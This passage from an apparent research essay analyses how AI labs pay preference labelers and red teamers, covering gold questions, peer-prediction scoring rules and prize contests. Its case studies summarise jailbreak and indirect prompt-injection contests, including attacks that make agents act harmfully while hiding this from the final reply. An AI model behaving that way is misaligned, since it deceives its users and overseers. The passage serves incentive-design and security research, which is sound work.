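A lab could also give red teamers a model with a planted weakness and see who finds it. Finding it would be some evidence of effort from people who find nothing else. But a planted weakness might be much easier or harder to find than a natural one, so missing it would be only weak evidence of low effort.

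### Close calls

The requirement that gold questions have certain answers sits badly with preference data, in which many pairs are close. Spot checks have the same difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how often a labeler's choice will match an expert's:

P(match) = ½ + 2η × (p − ½) × (pₑ − ½)

Here η is the share of pairs that the labeler judges carefully, p is the chance that a careful labeler prefers the first answer, and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. If both chances are 95%, a fully careful labeler matches the expert 90.5% of the time, and a labeler who flips coins matches 50% of the time. If both chances are 60%, the careful labeler matches the expert only 52% of the time.

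On three of the four datasets examined, a lab would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per person to identify careless labelers reliably, even with the best possible test. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is roughly 10 to 50 percent of a week's work. A lab that had enough expert time to check that many labels could have the experts do the labeling instead.

Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest giving a labeler some pairs twice. Someone who chooses at random will repeat their own choice half the time, while a careful labeler should nearly always repeat it, even if their tastes are unusual. The lab doesn't need an expert or a right answer. In their calculations, repeated questions identify careless labelers with fewer checks than an expert would need, especially where most pairs are close. The method's main weakness is that it assumes careless people choose at random. A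 labeler who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent without reading either one. Careful people may well also change their choices on close pairs more often than the model assumes.

A lab may need human judgment most on close pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about the gap between two scores is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance that a person prefers the first answer. That is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 for a pair on which 99% of people agree. The method for finding gold questions selects pairs whose labels the reward model can already predict, so the lab can use them to check the labeler but learns little from them about people's preferences. Clear pairs can still correct a reward model that is confidently wrong. Neither of the two papers on paying annotators reports a comparison between models trained on close pairs and models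 trained on clear ones.

Supporters of gold questions can rightly reply that labelers have to start reading before they know whether a pair is close, but it may take only a few seconds to see that both answers are decent. The labeler then knows that the pair is unlikely to be a gold question and can guess safely. Yin and colleagues' formula gives the same result if we replace ρ with the labeler's own estimate of the probability that the current task is a check. When that estimate falls to zero, the labeler has no financial reason to make an effort. Bonuses tied to gold questions therefore reward enough attention to notice a clear difference, but not the slower work of weighing two good answers.

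A lab could add harder gold questions, on which 80% of careful people agree. With ten of these and a pass mark of eight, careful labelers pass 68% of the time and labelers who flip a coin pass 5% of the time, so a bonus of about $32 would cover $20 of effort. But about a third of careful labelers would miss the bonus, and careful labelers whose tastes differ from the majority's would miss it more often. That gives them a reason to report the answer they think the lab has on file instead of the one they prefer.

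## The case for paying labelers for agreement with their peers

Peer prediction compares labelers with one another and doesn't need known right answers, so a lab can use it on the close calls where gold questions work badly. The simplest version pays for every match, which rewards people for hiding unusual opinions and for not reading. Better rules make careful, honest work pay more than hiding opinions or skipping the reading, but their guarantees depend on what labelers believe about one another and are weakest for people who know their tastes are unusual.

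### Why paying for matches fails

Suppose a lab shows the same two answers, one polite and one blunt, to two labelers and pays each 25 cents if they choose the same one. One labeler prefers the blunt answer, but knows that about 80% of people prefer the polite answer in pairs like this. Their own preference is some evidence that this blunt answer is unusually good, so they estimate a 40% chance that the other labeler also chose it. They therefore expect a 40% chance of earning the 25 cents if they answer honestly and 60% if they lie.

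*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition under which paying for matches encourages honesty. Whatever a labeler thinks of a pair, they must believe that a peer is more likely to share that opinion than to hold any other. The labeler who likes the blunt answer doesn't meet this condition, because they don't think a peer is most likely to agree with them.

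Small departures from honesty can also grow. Labelers' preferences vary in strength, but they report only a choice. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) examines this mismatch. Suppose each labeler privately rates how much better the first answer is, with 0 meaning no preference, and the average rating is 0.25 because the software tends to show the stronger answer first. A labeler expects a peer's rating to fall about halfway between their own rating and the average. Someone at −0.1 slightly prefers the second answer but expects the peer to be at about 0.08, and so votes for the first to match the peer. Everyone above a cutoff of −0.25 does the same. Once labelers expect this of one another, the cutoff moves to −0.75 and then to −1.75. Eventually almost everyone votes for the first answer without any conspiracy.

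Labelers can also reach full agreement at once by always answering "A". They then earn 25 cents per comparison, while honest labelers who agree 80% of the time earn 20 cents and have to read the responses. Nobody gains by being the only one to read, which makes this an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern of reports unrelated to the task.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof that every peer-prediction rule has at least one uninformative equilibrium, so no payment rule of this kind can eliminate such patterns. The paper also describes a worry that otherwise honest people might start misreporting to earn more. Designers have therefore tried to make honest reporting the equilibrium that pays best.

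### Paying for what an answer predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer-prediction rule in 2005. The lab treats a labeler's answer as a forecast of what a peer will say. It works out the probability q that its model of labelers, given this labeler's answer, assigned to the answer the peer actually gave. One payment formula that fits the method is

payment = 1 − (1 − q)²

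This is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an accurate forecast earns the most on average. In the example, if the labeler reports "blunt", the lab forecasts a 40% chance that the peer will say "blunt" too. It pays the labeler 64 cents if the peer does and 84 cents if the peer says "polite". Suppose people who prefer the polite answer have an 85% chance of meeting a peer who agrees. Reporting "polite" then earns 98 cents if the peer says "polite" and 28 cents if not. The labeler expects 76 cents for telling the truth and 70 cents for lying, and so has no financial reason to hide a minority opinion.

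But if everyone always says "polite", everyone gets 98 cents, while an honest group averages 85 cents. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) cites earlier work showing that this problem holds generally for the 2005 rule with "good" and "bad" ratings. Always saying "good" and always saying "bad" are both equilibria, and at least one of them pays more than telling the truth. The lab also has to know how labelers' opinions are related, and labelers have to share the lab's beliefs. The rule assumes that the accuracy of anyone who submits a report is fixed, so it doesn't account for labelers choosing how carefully to read.

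Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, spares the lab from having to know these beliefs. It asks each labeler for two things: their own choice, and a prediction of how many people will make each choice. A labeler who chooses answer k scores

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who choose k, ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the labeler's own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions, and α sets its weight.

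If 30% choose the blunt answer when the average prediction was 20%, each of them scores log(1.5), or about 0.41, on the left-hand term. People who choose the polite answer, at 70% against an average prediction of 79%, score about −0.12. Labelers can expect to score best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who prefers the blunt answer expects 40% of people to choose it, while someone who prefers the polite answer expects 15% to choose the blunt one. Each labeler therefore expects the crowd to underestimate support for the answer they prefer.

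Dasgupta and Ghosh say that honest reporting is the best-paid equilibrium, but the guarantee requires the number of people judging each pair to grow without limit. A lab that buys three or five labels per pair is far from that. A 2012 version by Witkowski and Parkes works with small groups and never fines anyone, but if everyone gives identical answers, they all earn the maximum.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models, includes a proof that the scores in every group add up to zero when the weight α is 1. An honest group then earns the same on average as one in which everyone says "polite" and predicts that everyone else will. When α is below 1, the honest group earns more on average. Some individual scores are still negative, so a lab that can't fine people has to add a fixed amount to everyone's pay.

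The truth serum still assumes that labelers start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen since. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and the largest barrier to using its method in practice. It proves that the method can work without the assumption if the pool of participants is large and diverse. A lab with thousands of labelers could perhaps meet that requirement across a project, but not on a single pair.

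### Subtracting agreement by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh use the fact that a labeler does many comparisons. Their rule pays for agreement on a shared comparison and subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, given how each person answers other comparisons:

score = (1 if the two match, otherwise 0) − [fᵢ × fⱼ + (1 − fᵢ) × (1 − fⱼ)]

Here fᵢ is the share of other comparisons on which the labeler says "A", and fⱼ is the corresponding share for the peer. The lab calculates the two shares from sets of comparisons that don't overlap.

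Suppose honest labelers agree on 80% of shared comparisons, and each says "A" 60% of the time. They would agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time by chance, so their average score is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. Two labelers who always say "A" match every time, but their chance agreement is also 100%, so they score 0. Two labelers who answer by tossing coins average 0 too, even if the coins are biased. A labeler who always says "A" also averages 0 against an honest peer, because they match 60% of the time and their chance agreement is 60%.

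The subtraction also protects minority opinions. The labeler who prefers the blunt answer thinks there is a 40% chance that the peer agrees, while people usually choose blunt answers 20% of the time. Reporting "blunt" therefore adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to their expected score, and reporting "polite" adds 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Labelers who expect most people to disagree with them can still score higher by reporting honestly, as long as their own preference makes a peer's agreement more likely than usual.

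Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. They assume that a right answer exists, even if nobody knows it, and that labelers who try find it more than half the time. Comparisons must also look alike before anyone reads them, so that labelers can't choose in advance which ones to work hard on, and labelers must not know who their peers are.

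Two bad equilibria remain. In one, nobody reads and everyone scores 0, and a labeler who starts reading alone still scores 0. In the other, everyone reads carefully but reports the opposite of what they think, and they earn exactly as much as they would by all reporting honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this second equilibrium unnatural and risky, and a lab could detect it by checking a few pairs where the right answer is obvious.

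One proposal for breaking the pattern in which nobody reads is to include a few trusted people who always work honestly. A labeler who might be scored against one of them can gain by reading. The lab needn't know who the trusted people are, and the proof works for any share of them, however small, but it assumes the lab can pay as much as necessary. If careful work on a batch of 100 comparisons costs $20 of effort and everyone else is honest, the lab has to pay about 71 cents per point ($20 / 28 points). If everyone else is careless and a labeler meets a trusted person on only 2% of comparisons, reading earns 0.56 points per batch, so the rate must be about $36 per point. At that rate, the lab would pay about $1,000 per batch once everyone became honest.

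A ban on fines also raises the cost. A mismatch gives a negative score on that comparison, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score. At 71 cents per point, a careful batch then costs about $91 instead of $20, because even a careless labeler collects $71. A lab could instead total the scores for the batch and pay nothing if the total is negative, which would cost only a few dollars more than $20. But the proof requires pay to rise in proportion to the score, and under this rule it no longer would.

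Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss known-answer checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. Three years later, Gao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a proof favoring simple spot checks. They judge payment rules by different standards. Dasgupta and Ghosh want honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium, while Gao and colleagues also worry about labelers who agree on something other than quality, such as the length of an answer.

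### The bonus-penalty rule

The chance-agreement rule requires interchangeable tasks, and comparisons between model answers aren't interchangeable. If people prefer answer X to answer Z, and Z to Y, they will probably prefer X to Y, so the first two comparisons help predict the third. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule for preference labels on this connection.

The rule uses three answers to the same prompt and three labelers, each of whom makes one comparison. Suppose Ann compares X with Y, Ben compares Z with Y, and Carl compares Z with X. Each report s is 1 if the labeler prefers the answer named first and −1 otherwise. Ann's payment is

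s(Ann) × s(Ben) − s(Ann) × s(Carl)

If Ann chooses X over Y, she earns 2 when Ben prefers Z to Y and Carl prefers X to Z, because Z then falls between X and Y in the order she reported. She loses 2 when Ben prefers Y to Z and Carl prefers Z to X, which gives the opposite order. Otherwise she gets 0, for example when Z is so good that both peers choose it.

Suppose the three answers have reward-model scores of 2 for X, 1 for Z and 0 for Y. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of people prefer Z to Y and 27% prefer Z to X. On average, Ann earns 2 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.92, if she chooses X and loses the same amount if she chooses Y. If everyone always picks the answer named first, the bonus and the penalty cancel, so everyone gets 0.

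The rule relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If most people prefer X to Z, and most prefer Z to Y, then the majority for X over Y must be larger than either of those majorities. In the example, that majority is 88%. Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that the answers look equally promising before anyone reads them, and that it makes no difference which labeler gets which pair. Then honesty is an equilibrium, and it pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. They also prove that this is the only payment rule based on three such reports that makes honesty strictly best whenever one peer is more likely than the other to agree with the labeler, apart from versions that rescale the payment or add amounts the labeler can't influence.

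Labelers again earn as much when everyone reports the opposite of their opinion as when everyone reports truthfully. They may earn more in equilibria where different labelers follow different strategies, but Chen, Feng and Yu think these are unlikely to arise because they would take complicated coordination.

The assumption that labelers are interchangeable is harder to accept. Suppose 30% of people want brief answers and 70% want long ones, and Ann, who likes brevity, compares a short answer X with a long answer Y. The third answer, Z, is of medium length. Ben has a 30% chance of preferring Z to Y, and Carl has a 70% chance of preferring Z to X. On average, Ann loses 0.8 by telling the truth and gains 0.8 by lying. Chen, Feng and Yu give a similar example about buyers of new phones, but consider the assumption reasonable for judging the quality of language-model answers. It may be reasonable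 for factual errors or broken code, but it seems less so for tone, length or how much to hedge, where people's tastes differ in predictable ways.

They tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, chosen to avoid large violations of transitivity. More than 75% of people had a positive average payment with the real rankings, compared with about 50% when random choices replaced everyone's rankings. So up to a quarter of apparently honest people would have earned nothing or owed money, even in a favorable sample and after averaging over 100 draws each. These people ranked the sushi without facing the payment rule, so the test can't show how they would have responded to it.

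The rule also has practical drawbacks. Every pair needs two companion pairs that share a third answer, so the lab may need up to six times as many comparisons, although it can train on the extra labels too. Since payments can be as low as −2, a lab that can't fine people has to add 2 to each payment, not the 1 that the paper suggests.

Manyika and colleagues proposed another design for preference labels in 2025, called Acyclic Peer Agreement. It models how people choose between answers using the assumptions of reward-model training. They say a good rule should prevent stable patterns of reporting without reading ("uninformed equilibrium incompatibility"), make honest reporting an equilibrium ("ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility"), and reward effort ("effort competitiveness"). They "hope to prove" that their design can do all three. Until they do, a lab has less reason to adopt it than the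 bonus-penalty rule, whose guarantees have been proved.

### When pay depends on a cutoff

The guarantees so far concern average scores. They apply when a labeler's pay and the value they place on it both rise in proportion to the score. But a vendor might give a bonus to anyone above a pass mark or drop anyone below a minimum, and most people dislike uncertain pay. A labeler may then care more about avoiding a bad score than about getting a high average.

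The chance-agreement rule can stop working when pay isn't linear in the score, as Zhang and colleagues show with a case like this one. Suppose the lab scores two comparisons with a version of the rule, using each one to estimate chance agreement for the other. Honest labelers again agree 80% of the time and say "A" 60% of the time. An honest labeler scores 1 with probability 30%, 0 with probability 68% and −1 with probability 2%, which averages 0.28. A labeler who always says "A" scores exactly 0 every time. If the vendor dismisses anyone with a negative score, always saying "A" is the only safe choice.

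"Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction" proposes a stricter standard, stochastic dominance. For every possible cutoff score, an honest labeler must be at least as likely to reach it as someone using any other strategy. Honesty is then the best strategy under any payment that rises with the score, whether it's based on a pass mark, a prize or a wage. None of the existing rules examined in the paper meets this standard without strong assumptions about how labelers' opinions are related.

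One fix is to turn the score into a lottery. If scores run from −1 to 1, a labeler with a score of 0.28 gets a 64% chance of a fixed prize. Because the labeler either wins the prize or doesn't, the best strategy is the one with the highest average score, which gives the highest chance of winning. But the lottery discards most of what the lab has learned about a labeler. For simple agreement over 100 comparisons, it makes the score ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to random variation. Splitting the comparisons into groups and running a lottery for each recovers part of the loss.

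Zhang and colleagues prefer a design called enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many of each labeler's answers will be "A". Suppose the target is 60 out of 100 and a labeler answers "A" 75 times. The software picks 15 of those answers at random, changes them to "B", and then pays the labeler for each answer that matches a peer's. Labelers gain nothing by choosing the popular answer too often, because the software reverses the excess. If everyone always answers "A", they match 60 or fewer times out of 100, while honest labelers who answer "A" 60 times and agree 80% of the time keep their roughly 80 matches.

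For questions with two possible answers, enforced agreement meets the stricter standard if a peer is more likely to hold an opinion when the labeler holds it too. The proof doesn't extend to questions with three or more options. It also covers only the case where one labeler deviates while the peer is honest, so a group could still agree to say "A" on the first 60 questions and "B" on the rest, and they would match every time unless the lab shuffles the questions.

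Zhang and colleagues then simulated 50 workers whose answers followed the pattern of real labels for chemical compounds. They compared a bonus for scoring above the 75th percentile with payments proportional to the score. Enforced agreement combined with the percentile bonus needed the smallest budget, and its advantage grew as the lab demanded more effort. The simulated workers responded exactly as the theory predicts, so a lab can expect at most these savings with real people.

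### Agreement on rankings

Plain agreement can work after all if labelers rank answers that they have no reason to tell apart beforehand. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, have each labeler rank several answers and score every pair of labelers by

score = (number of pairs ranked in the same order) − (number of pairs ranked in opposite orders)

If one labeler ranks three answers X, Y, Z and a peer ranks them X, Z, Y, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Identical rankings score 3 and reversed ones score −3.

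Paying for matches failed earlier because labelers knew which answer was likely to be popular. Here the answers must be interchangeable before anyone reads them, so a labeler's only evidence about other people's rankings is their own opinion of the answers. In the example with private ratings, the average rating becomes 0 when the software shows the answers in random order. A labeler whose rating is −0.1 then expects a peer's to be −0.05, on the same side of 0, so they do best by reporting truthfully. This handles people who feel preferences by degrees but report only an order, which earlier peer-prediction rules often don't.

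The other main assumption is that an underlying order exists and that every labeler is more likely to see two answers in that order than in reverse. Labelers may differ in accuracy. Several standard ranking models satisfy this assumption, including a version of Bradley-Terry for longer lists. The paper proves that honest ranking then meets the stricter standard of stochastic dominance, so a lab could set a pass mark or a minimum score for rehiring. The rule also works when labelers only sort answers into tiers or pick the best few.

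If each labeler ranks only some of the answers, the lab should score them against one randomly chosen peer. Adding up scores from several peers can break the guarantee, because some peers are more accurate than others. If the lab uses a pass mark, an honest labeler could then be more likely to get the lowest score than one who misreports a pair.

Labelers still earn the maximum if they all give the same fixed ranking, such as the order on the screen. A lab can prevent this by rephrasing the answers and shuffling them separately for each labeler, so that labelers don't see a common order. Ranking honestly then pays more than every other strategy the proof covers, except everyone reversing their ranking, which pays the same. But the guarantee doesn't hold if labelers can coordinate on something easy to spot that shuffling doesn't hide, such as the length of an answer.

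In simulations with 25 labelers, the ranking score responded more strongly to a labeler's accuracy than six other scoring methods did as the number of items grew. In the paper's test of the rule on the sushi data, real rankings usually earned more than random ones, though not at every cutoff, and average pay fell steadily as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking. The score therefore seems to track care fairly well even when its assumptions hold only roughly. The sushi result is weaker support for using a pass mark, which relies on the guarantee holding at every cutoff.

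### Labelers who know they are different, or who want something else

The ranking rule assumes that labelers share one order and disagree only by mistake. A labeler in the 30% who like brief answers knows that their disagreement with the majority is a difference in taste. They expect most peers to rank the long answer above the short one, so they earn more by reporting that order than their own. Shuffling the answers doesn't help, because they recognize the long one when they read it. A lab could score people only against peers with similar tastes, but it would need to learn those tastes from labelers' reports before it had given them an incentive to report honestly.

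How much damage paying for agreement does depends on what the lab wants to learn. If it wants to know which of two explanations of a lease is more accurate, labelers can reasonably expect their peers to see what they see, so paying for agreement is reasonable. But if it wants to learn that 30% of tenants prefer a short explanation, paying for agreement encourages those tenants to hide their preference. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works better in this case, provided that when one labeler chooses the short explanation, a peer is more likely than usual to choose it too.

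All these rules also assume that labelers care about their answers only because of the pay, but some may want to influence the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under existing training methods, even one labeler who misreports to pull the model toward their own preferences can make it arbitrarily bad for everyone else. Under peer-prediction pay, a labeler who exaggerates will match fewer peers and earn less, but someone who cares enough about the result may accept the lower pay. The proof concerns the worst case, and a lab that averages thousands of labels would normally face less danger from one person.

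Other labelers may have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the least consistent labelers from the data, the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Peer prediction can give labelers a reason to report such a preference honestly, but it can't turn it into a considered view. If two labelers respond to the same cue, such as a confident tone, they will agree more often than chance, and the rule will pay them for it.

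## The case for paying by rank: contests and prize pools

A contest pays participants by how they rank against one another. The payer can fix the total cost in advance and doesn't have to decide what each finding or score is worth. Ranking also protects participants from bad luck that affects everyone. If a lab makes its model much harder to break, a red teamer paid per success earns less for the same effort, but the best red teamer in a contest still wins first prize. Zhang and Schoenebeck cite a 1983 result by Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey that contests do better than individual performance pay when this shared luck varies enough, and worse when there is none.

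### How much effort a prize buys

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of a contest in 1980. Each entrant spends some effort, which we can measure in dollars, and the chance of winning equals the entrant's share of everyone's effort. An entrant who spends x while the others spend a total of Y expects to gain

V × x / (x + Y) − x

where V is the prize. Another dollar of effort is worthwhile as long as it adds more than a dollar to the expected winnings, so the entrant stops when

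V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If n entrants are equally able, they all spend the same amount. Y is then (n − 1) × x, and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1) × V / n²

A $10,000 prize therefore draws $900 of effort from each of ten entrants, but only $99 from each of a hundred. Total effort rises slightly, from $9,000 to $9,900, while each entrant's expected profit falls from $100 to $1.

A lab should limit entry to a contest if it wants to find a weakness that is hard to find, and let everyone in if it wants broad coverage. Suppose a dangerous jailbreak takes $500 worth of work to find. With ten entrants, each would work long enough to find it, but with a hundred, all of them would give up first. If the model instead has many weaknesses that each take an hour or two to find, a hundred people with different ideas will probably uncover more of them than ten would.

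Unequal skill reduces effort. Suppose two people compete for the $10,000, and one needs four hours to make the progress that the other makes in one. In Tullock's model, each spends $1,600 worth of time, compared with $2,500 if both were as able as the stronger one. The weaker entrant tries less hard because they have only a 20% chance of winning, and the stronger one can then try less hard too. Together they make 40% of the progress that two strong entrants would. A person facing two equally able leaders does best not to enter if they need at least twice as long as either leader to make the same progress.

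### One prize or several

Contests often pay more than one prize. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) offered $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to the top four teams. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang's *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) works out how to divide a fixed prize pool to get the most effort from equally able entrants when performance is effort plus luck.

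The best way to divide the prize money depends on how often luck produces extreme results. If luck roughly follows a normal distribution, a single prize for the winner draws out the most effort. If luck has a heavy tail, meaning that someone occasionally produces work far better than everyone else's by chance, the payer should give an equal share to everyone who meets a minimum standard. The luckiest person then often wins by a wide margin, so a little more effort rarely changes who comes first. Drugov and colleagues note that equal shares leave effectively no competition, and that individual bonuses would work just as well.

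Red-team findings vary so much in value that they look closer to the heavy-tailed case. This favors paying everyone who produces, say, a reproducible attack of a given severity, which is almost a bounty. But the model leaves out differences in skill, which are at least partly the reason when a red teamer keeps finding the best attacks.

When luck has one most common level, the best minimum standard is the most common level of performance, because a little extra effort then most often turns a failure into a pass. A standard can also be too high for anyone to meet. In the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that Drugov and colleagues use as an example, the best vehicle covered 7.32 of the 142 miles. DARPA, the US military's research agency, may still have achieved its aim of speeding up work in the field.

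### Turning labelers' scores into ranks

Gold questions, spot checks and peer prediction all give the lab a score for each labeler rather than a set of findings. Zhang and Schoenebeck propose ranking labelers by these scores and paying them by rank.

The paper starts from the high cost of linear bonuses when payments can't be negative. Suppose a labeler who makes full effort scores 10 on average and needs $10 to compensate for that effort. At 90% effort, the labeler scores 9.9 and needs $9. The lowest possible score is 0. The labeler needs another $1 for the last tenth of the effort, which adds only 0.1 points, so the lab must pay $10 per point, and a labeler who makes full effort earns $100 on average. If the lab could fine people, it could subtract 9 from every score before multiplying by 10, and full effort would earn $10. (The paper subtracts 9.9, which would leave only $1.) But a labeler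 who scored 0 would then owe $90.

Under a ranking, the lab doesn't have to pay for the nine points that both kinds of labeler get. Suppose ten labelers compete for one prize, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. If everyone makes full effort, each has a 10% chance of winning. A labeler who eases off to 90% effort saves $1 of effort but lowers that chance to about 9.25%, so a prize of about $134 is enough to offset the saving. That is about $13 per labeler instead of $100, although the lab may need a larger prize to deter bigger cuts in effort.

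The size of the prize depends on how strongly the score responds to effort compared with how much it varies by luck. Zhang and Schoenebeck call this ratio sensitivity:

sensitivity = (rise in average score per unit of extra effort) / (standard deviation of the score)

They prove that a lab with a more sensitive score never has to pay more in total for the same effort, and usually pays less. If luck moved the scores by 1 point instead of 2, the score would be twice as sensitive, and a prize of about $69 would be enough to keep workers from easing off.

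That prize would also be too small to cover the labelers' effort. Ten fully careful labelers spend $100 worth of effort between them, so each would lose about $3 on average and would do better not to take part. A bigger first prize covers their costs but can also make them work harder than the lab asked, which raises their costs again. The lab can instead pay more people, for example by giving the same amount to everyone in the top half, which raises total pay without giving labelers as strong a reason to compete for first place. Zhang and Schoenebeck show that in large groups, a lab that needs to cover labelers' costs should almost always spread the prizes. They also cite work by Ajay Kalra and Mengze Shi, who found that the more people dislike risk, the more of them should win something.

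A single prize can also give labelers a reason to misreport, even if honesty earns the highest average score. Suppose 50 honest labelers average 10 points with a standard deviation of 1, so each has a 2% chance of coming first. If one of them misreports in a way that lowers their average to 9.5 but raises their standard deviation to 1.5, perhaps by gambling on unusual answers, their chance of coming first doubles to about 4%. The wider spread helps because only first place is paid, so finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

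The remedy is to add random noise to every score before ranking. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the gambler's scores are hardly more spread out than anyone else's, but their average is still lower. The gambler's chance of winning falls to about 1.8%, so honest labeling earns more. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that enough noise always makes honesty the best choice in a single-prize contest, provided that honest labelers already score highest on average. The noise also makes the score less sensitive to effort. In this example, the spread of honest scores rises from 1 point to about 3.2, so the prize needed to motivate the same effort roughly triples. Dividing the prize money among more ranks also helps, because a gambler then needs a larger increase in spread to gain anything.

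Red teaming is different, because a lab may want people to take risks. An attack that probably won't work, but would reveal a serious weakness if it did, can be worth more to the lab than a reliable variation on a known trick. A large first prize encourages people to try such attacks.

Zhang and Schoenebeck compared linear pay with pay by rank in simulations of 52 workers, each answering 100 of 1,000 tasks. They based the workers' accuracy on two real crowdsourcing datasets. For almost every level of effort, linear pay cost much more than pay by rank, even after they added the noise needed for honesty. Pay by rank also came fairly close to the lowest possible cost, which is just enough to compensate workers for their effort. The difference was especially large for peer-prediction scores with no lower limit, because adding a fixed amount can't guarantee that linear pay based on such a score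 never goes negative.

The simulated workers were all equally skilled, and Tullock's model suggests that contests work less well when skill varies. The researchers also tested only a limited set of dishonest strategies, and they acknowledge that one they didn't consider might work.

### Two contests at DEF CON

DEF CON, an annual hacking convention, hosted a public red-teaming contest in August 2023. About 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to earn points by making models from eight companies misbehave. The organizers offered the top scorer a high-end Nvidia graphics card. If the card was worth $5,000, Tullock's formula predicts about $2 of effort per person. Most people must have come for reasons other than the prize, such as curiosity.

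In 2024 the organizers paid mainly per finding. Participants looked for flaws missing from the published documentation of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* explains that a report earned a bounty if it led a panel to change the documentation, and that participants could appeal. The organizers also offered a grand prize for the best single submission, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published the winner's account.

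The winner's first bounty was for an ordinary jailbreak that switched between languages. On the second day, the organizers added a higher tier for substantial flaws, which participants had to demonstrate with hundreds of samples. The winner then asked OLMo for help with laws that don't exist, and it invented summaries of them. After finding eight prompts that worked reliably, the winner stopped, partly because the model was slow. The judges said a high-tier bounty would take 20 prompts, and the winner wrote 12 more. The minimum standard led the winner to resume work, as the theory predicts for a standard just within reach. It also led the winner to pursue a flaw that affected a whole class of uses instead of single jailbreaks.

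### Gray Swan's arena

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs the best-documented series of contests. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) announced $40,000 in bounties for breaking as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, said that red teamers in the early contests broke some open models within minutes, and that clever ones could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

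A larger contest ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with money from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants tried to make AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions, break their rules. The rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* divide the $171,800 in prizes as follows:

- $86,000 went by rank to the people who broke the most combinations of model and target behavior.
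- $45,000 went to participants in proportion to their number of successful breaks.
- $25,800 was for $300 bonuses to the first person to break a given model on all of a week's target behaviors.
- $10,000 went to the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models wrongly refused.
- $5,000 went to the first 50 newcomers to succeed, at $100 each.

Each contestant's share of the $45,000 equals their share of the total. In Tullock's model, that share is their chance of winning the whole prize, but the incentives are the same for people who don't mind risk. The leaderboard prizes went down to 100th place, so the organizers spread the money much more widely than Microsoft did.

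According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. That works out at less than $3 of prize money per successful attack.

A contest in late 2025 covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Each attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, which works out to about $4.60 in prize money per success. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

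Another advantage of running a contest on a shared platform is that it records failed attempts, so the lab can use rates like these to estimate how hard a model is to break. Normally, a red teamer who submits nothing leaves the lab with no evidence of effort. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such contests "a unique way to assess" how secure AI systems are. Gray Swan hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant, and most models were each attacked by 130 to 160 people. Skilled people still influenced the results far more than others, and everyone could choose where to spend their time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

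Successful attacks also differ in value. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of them, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. No attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus. A leaderboard that counts breaks, like the one in spring 2025, scores both kinds of attack equally.

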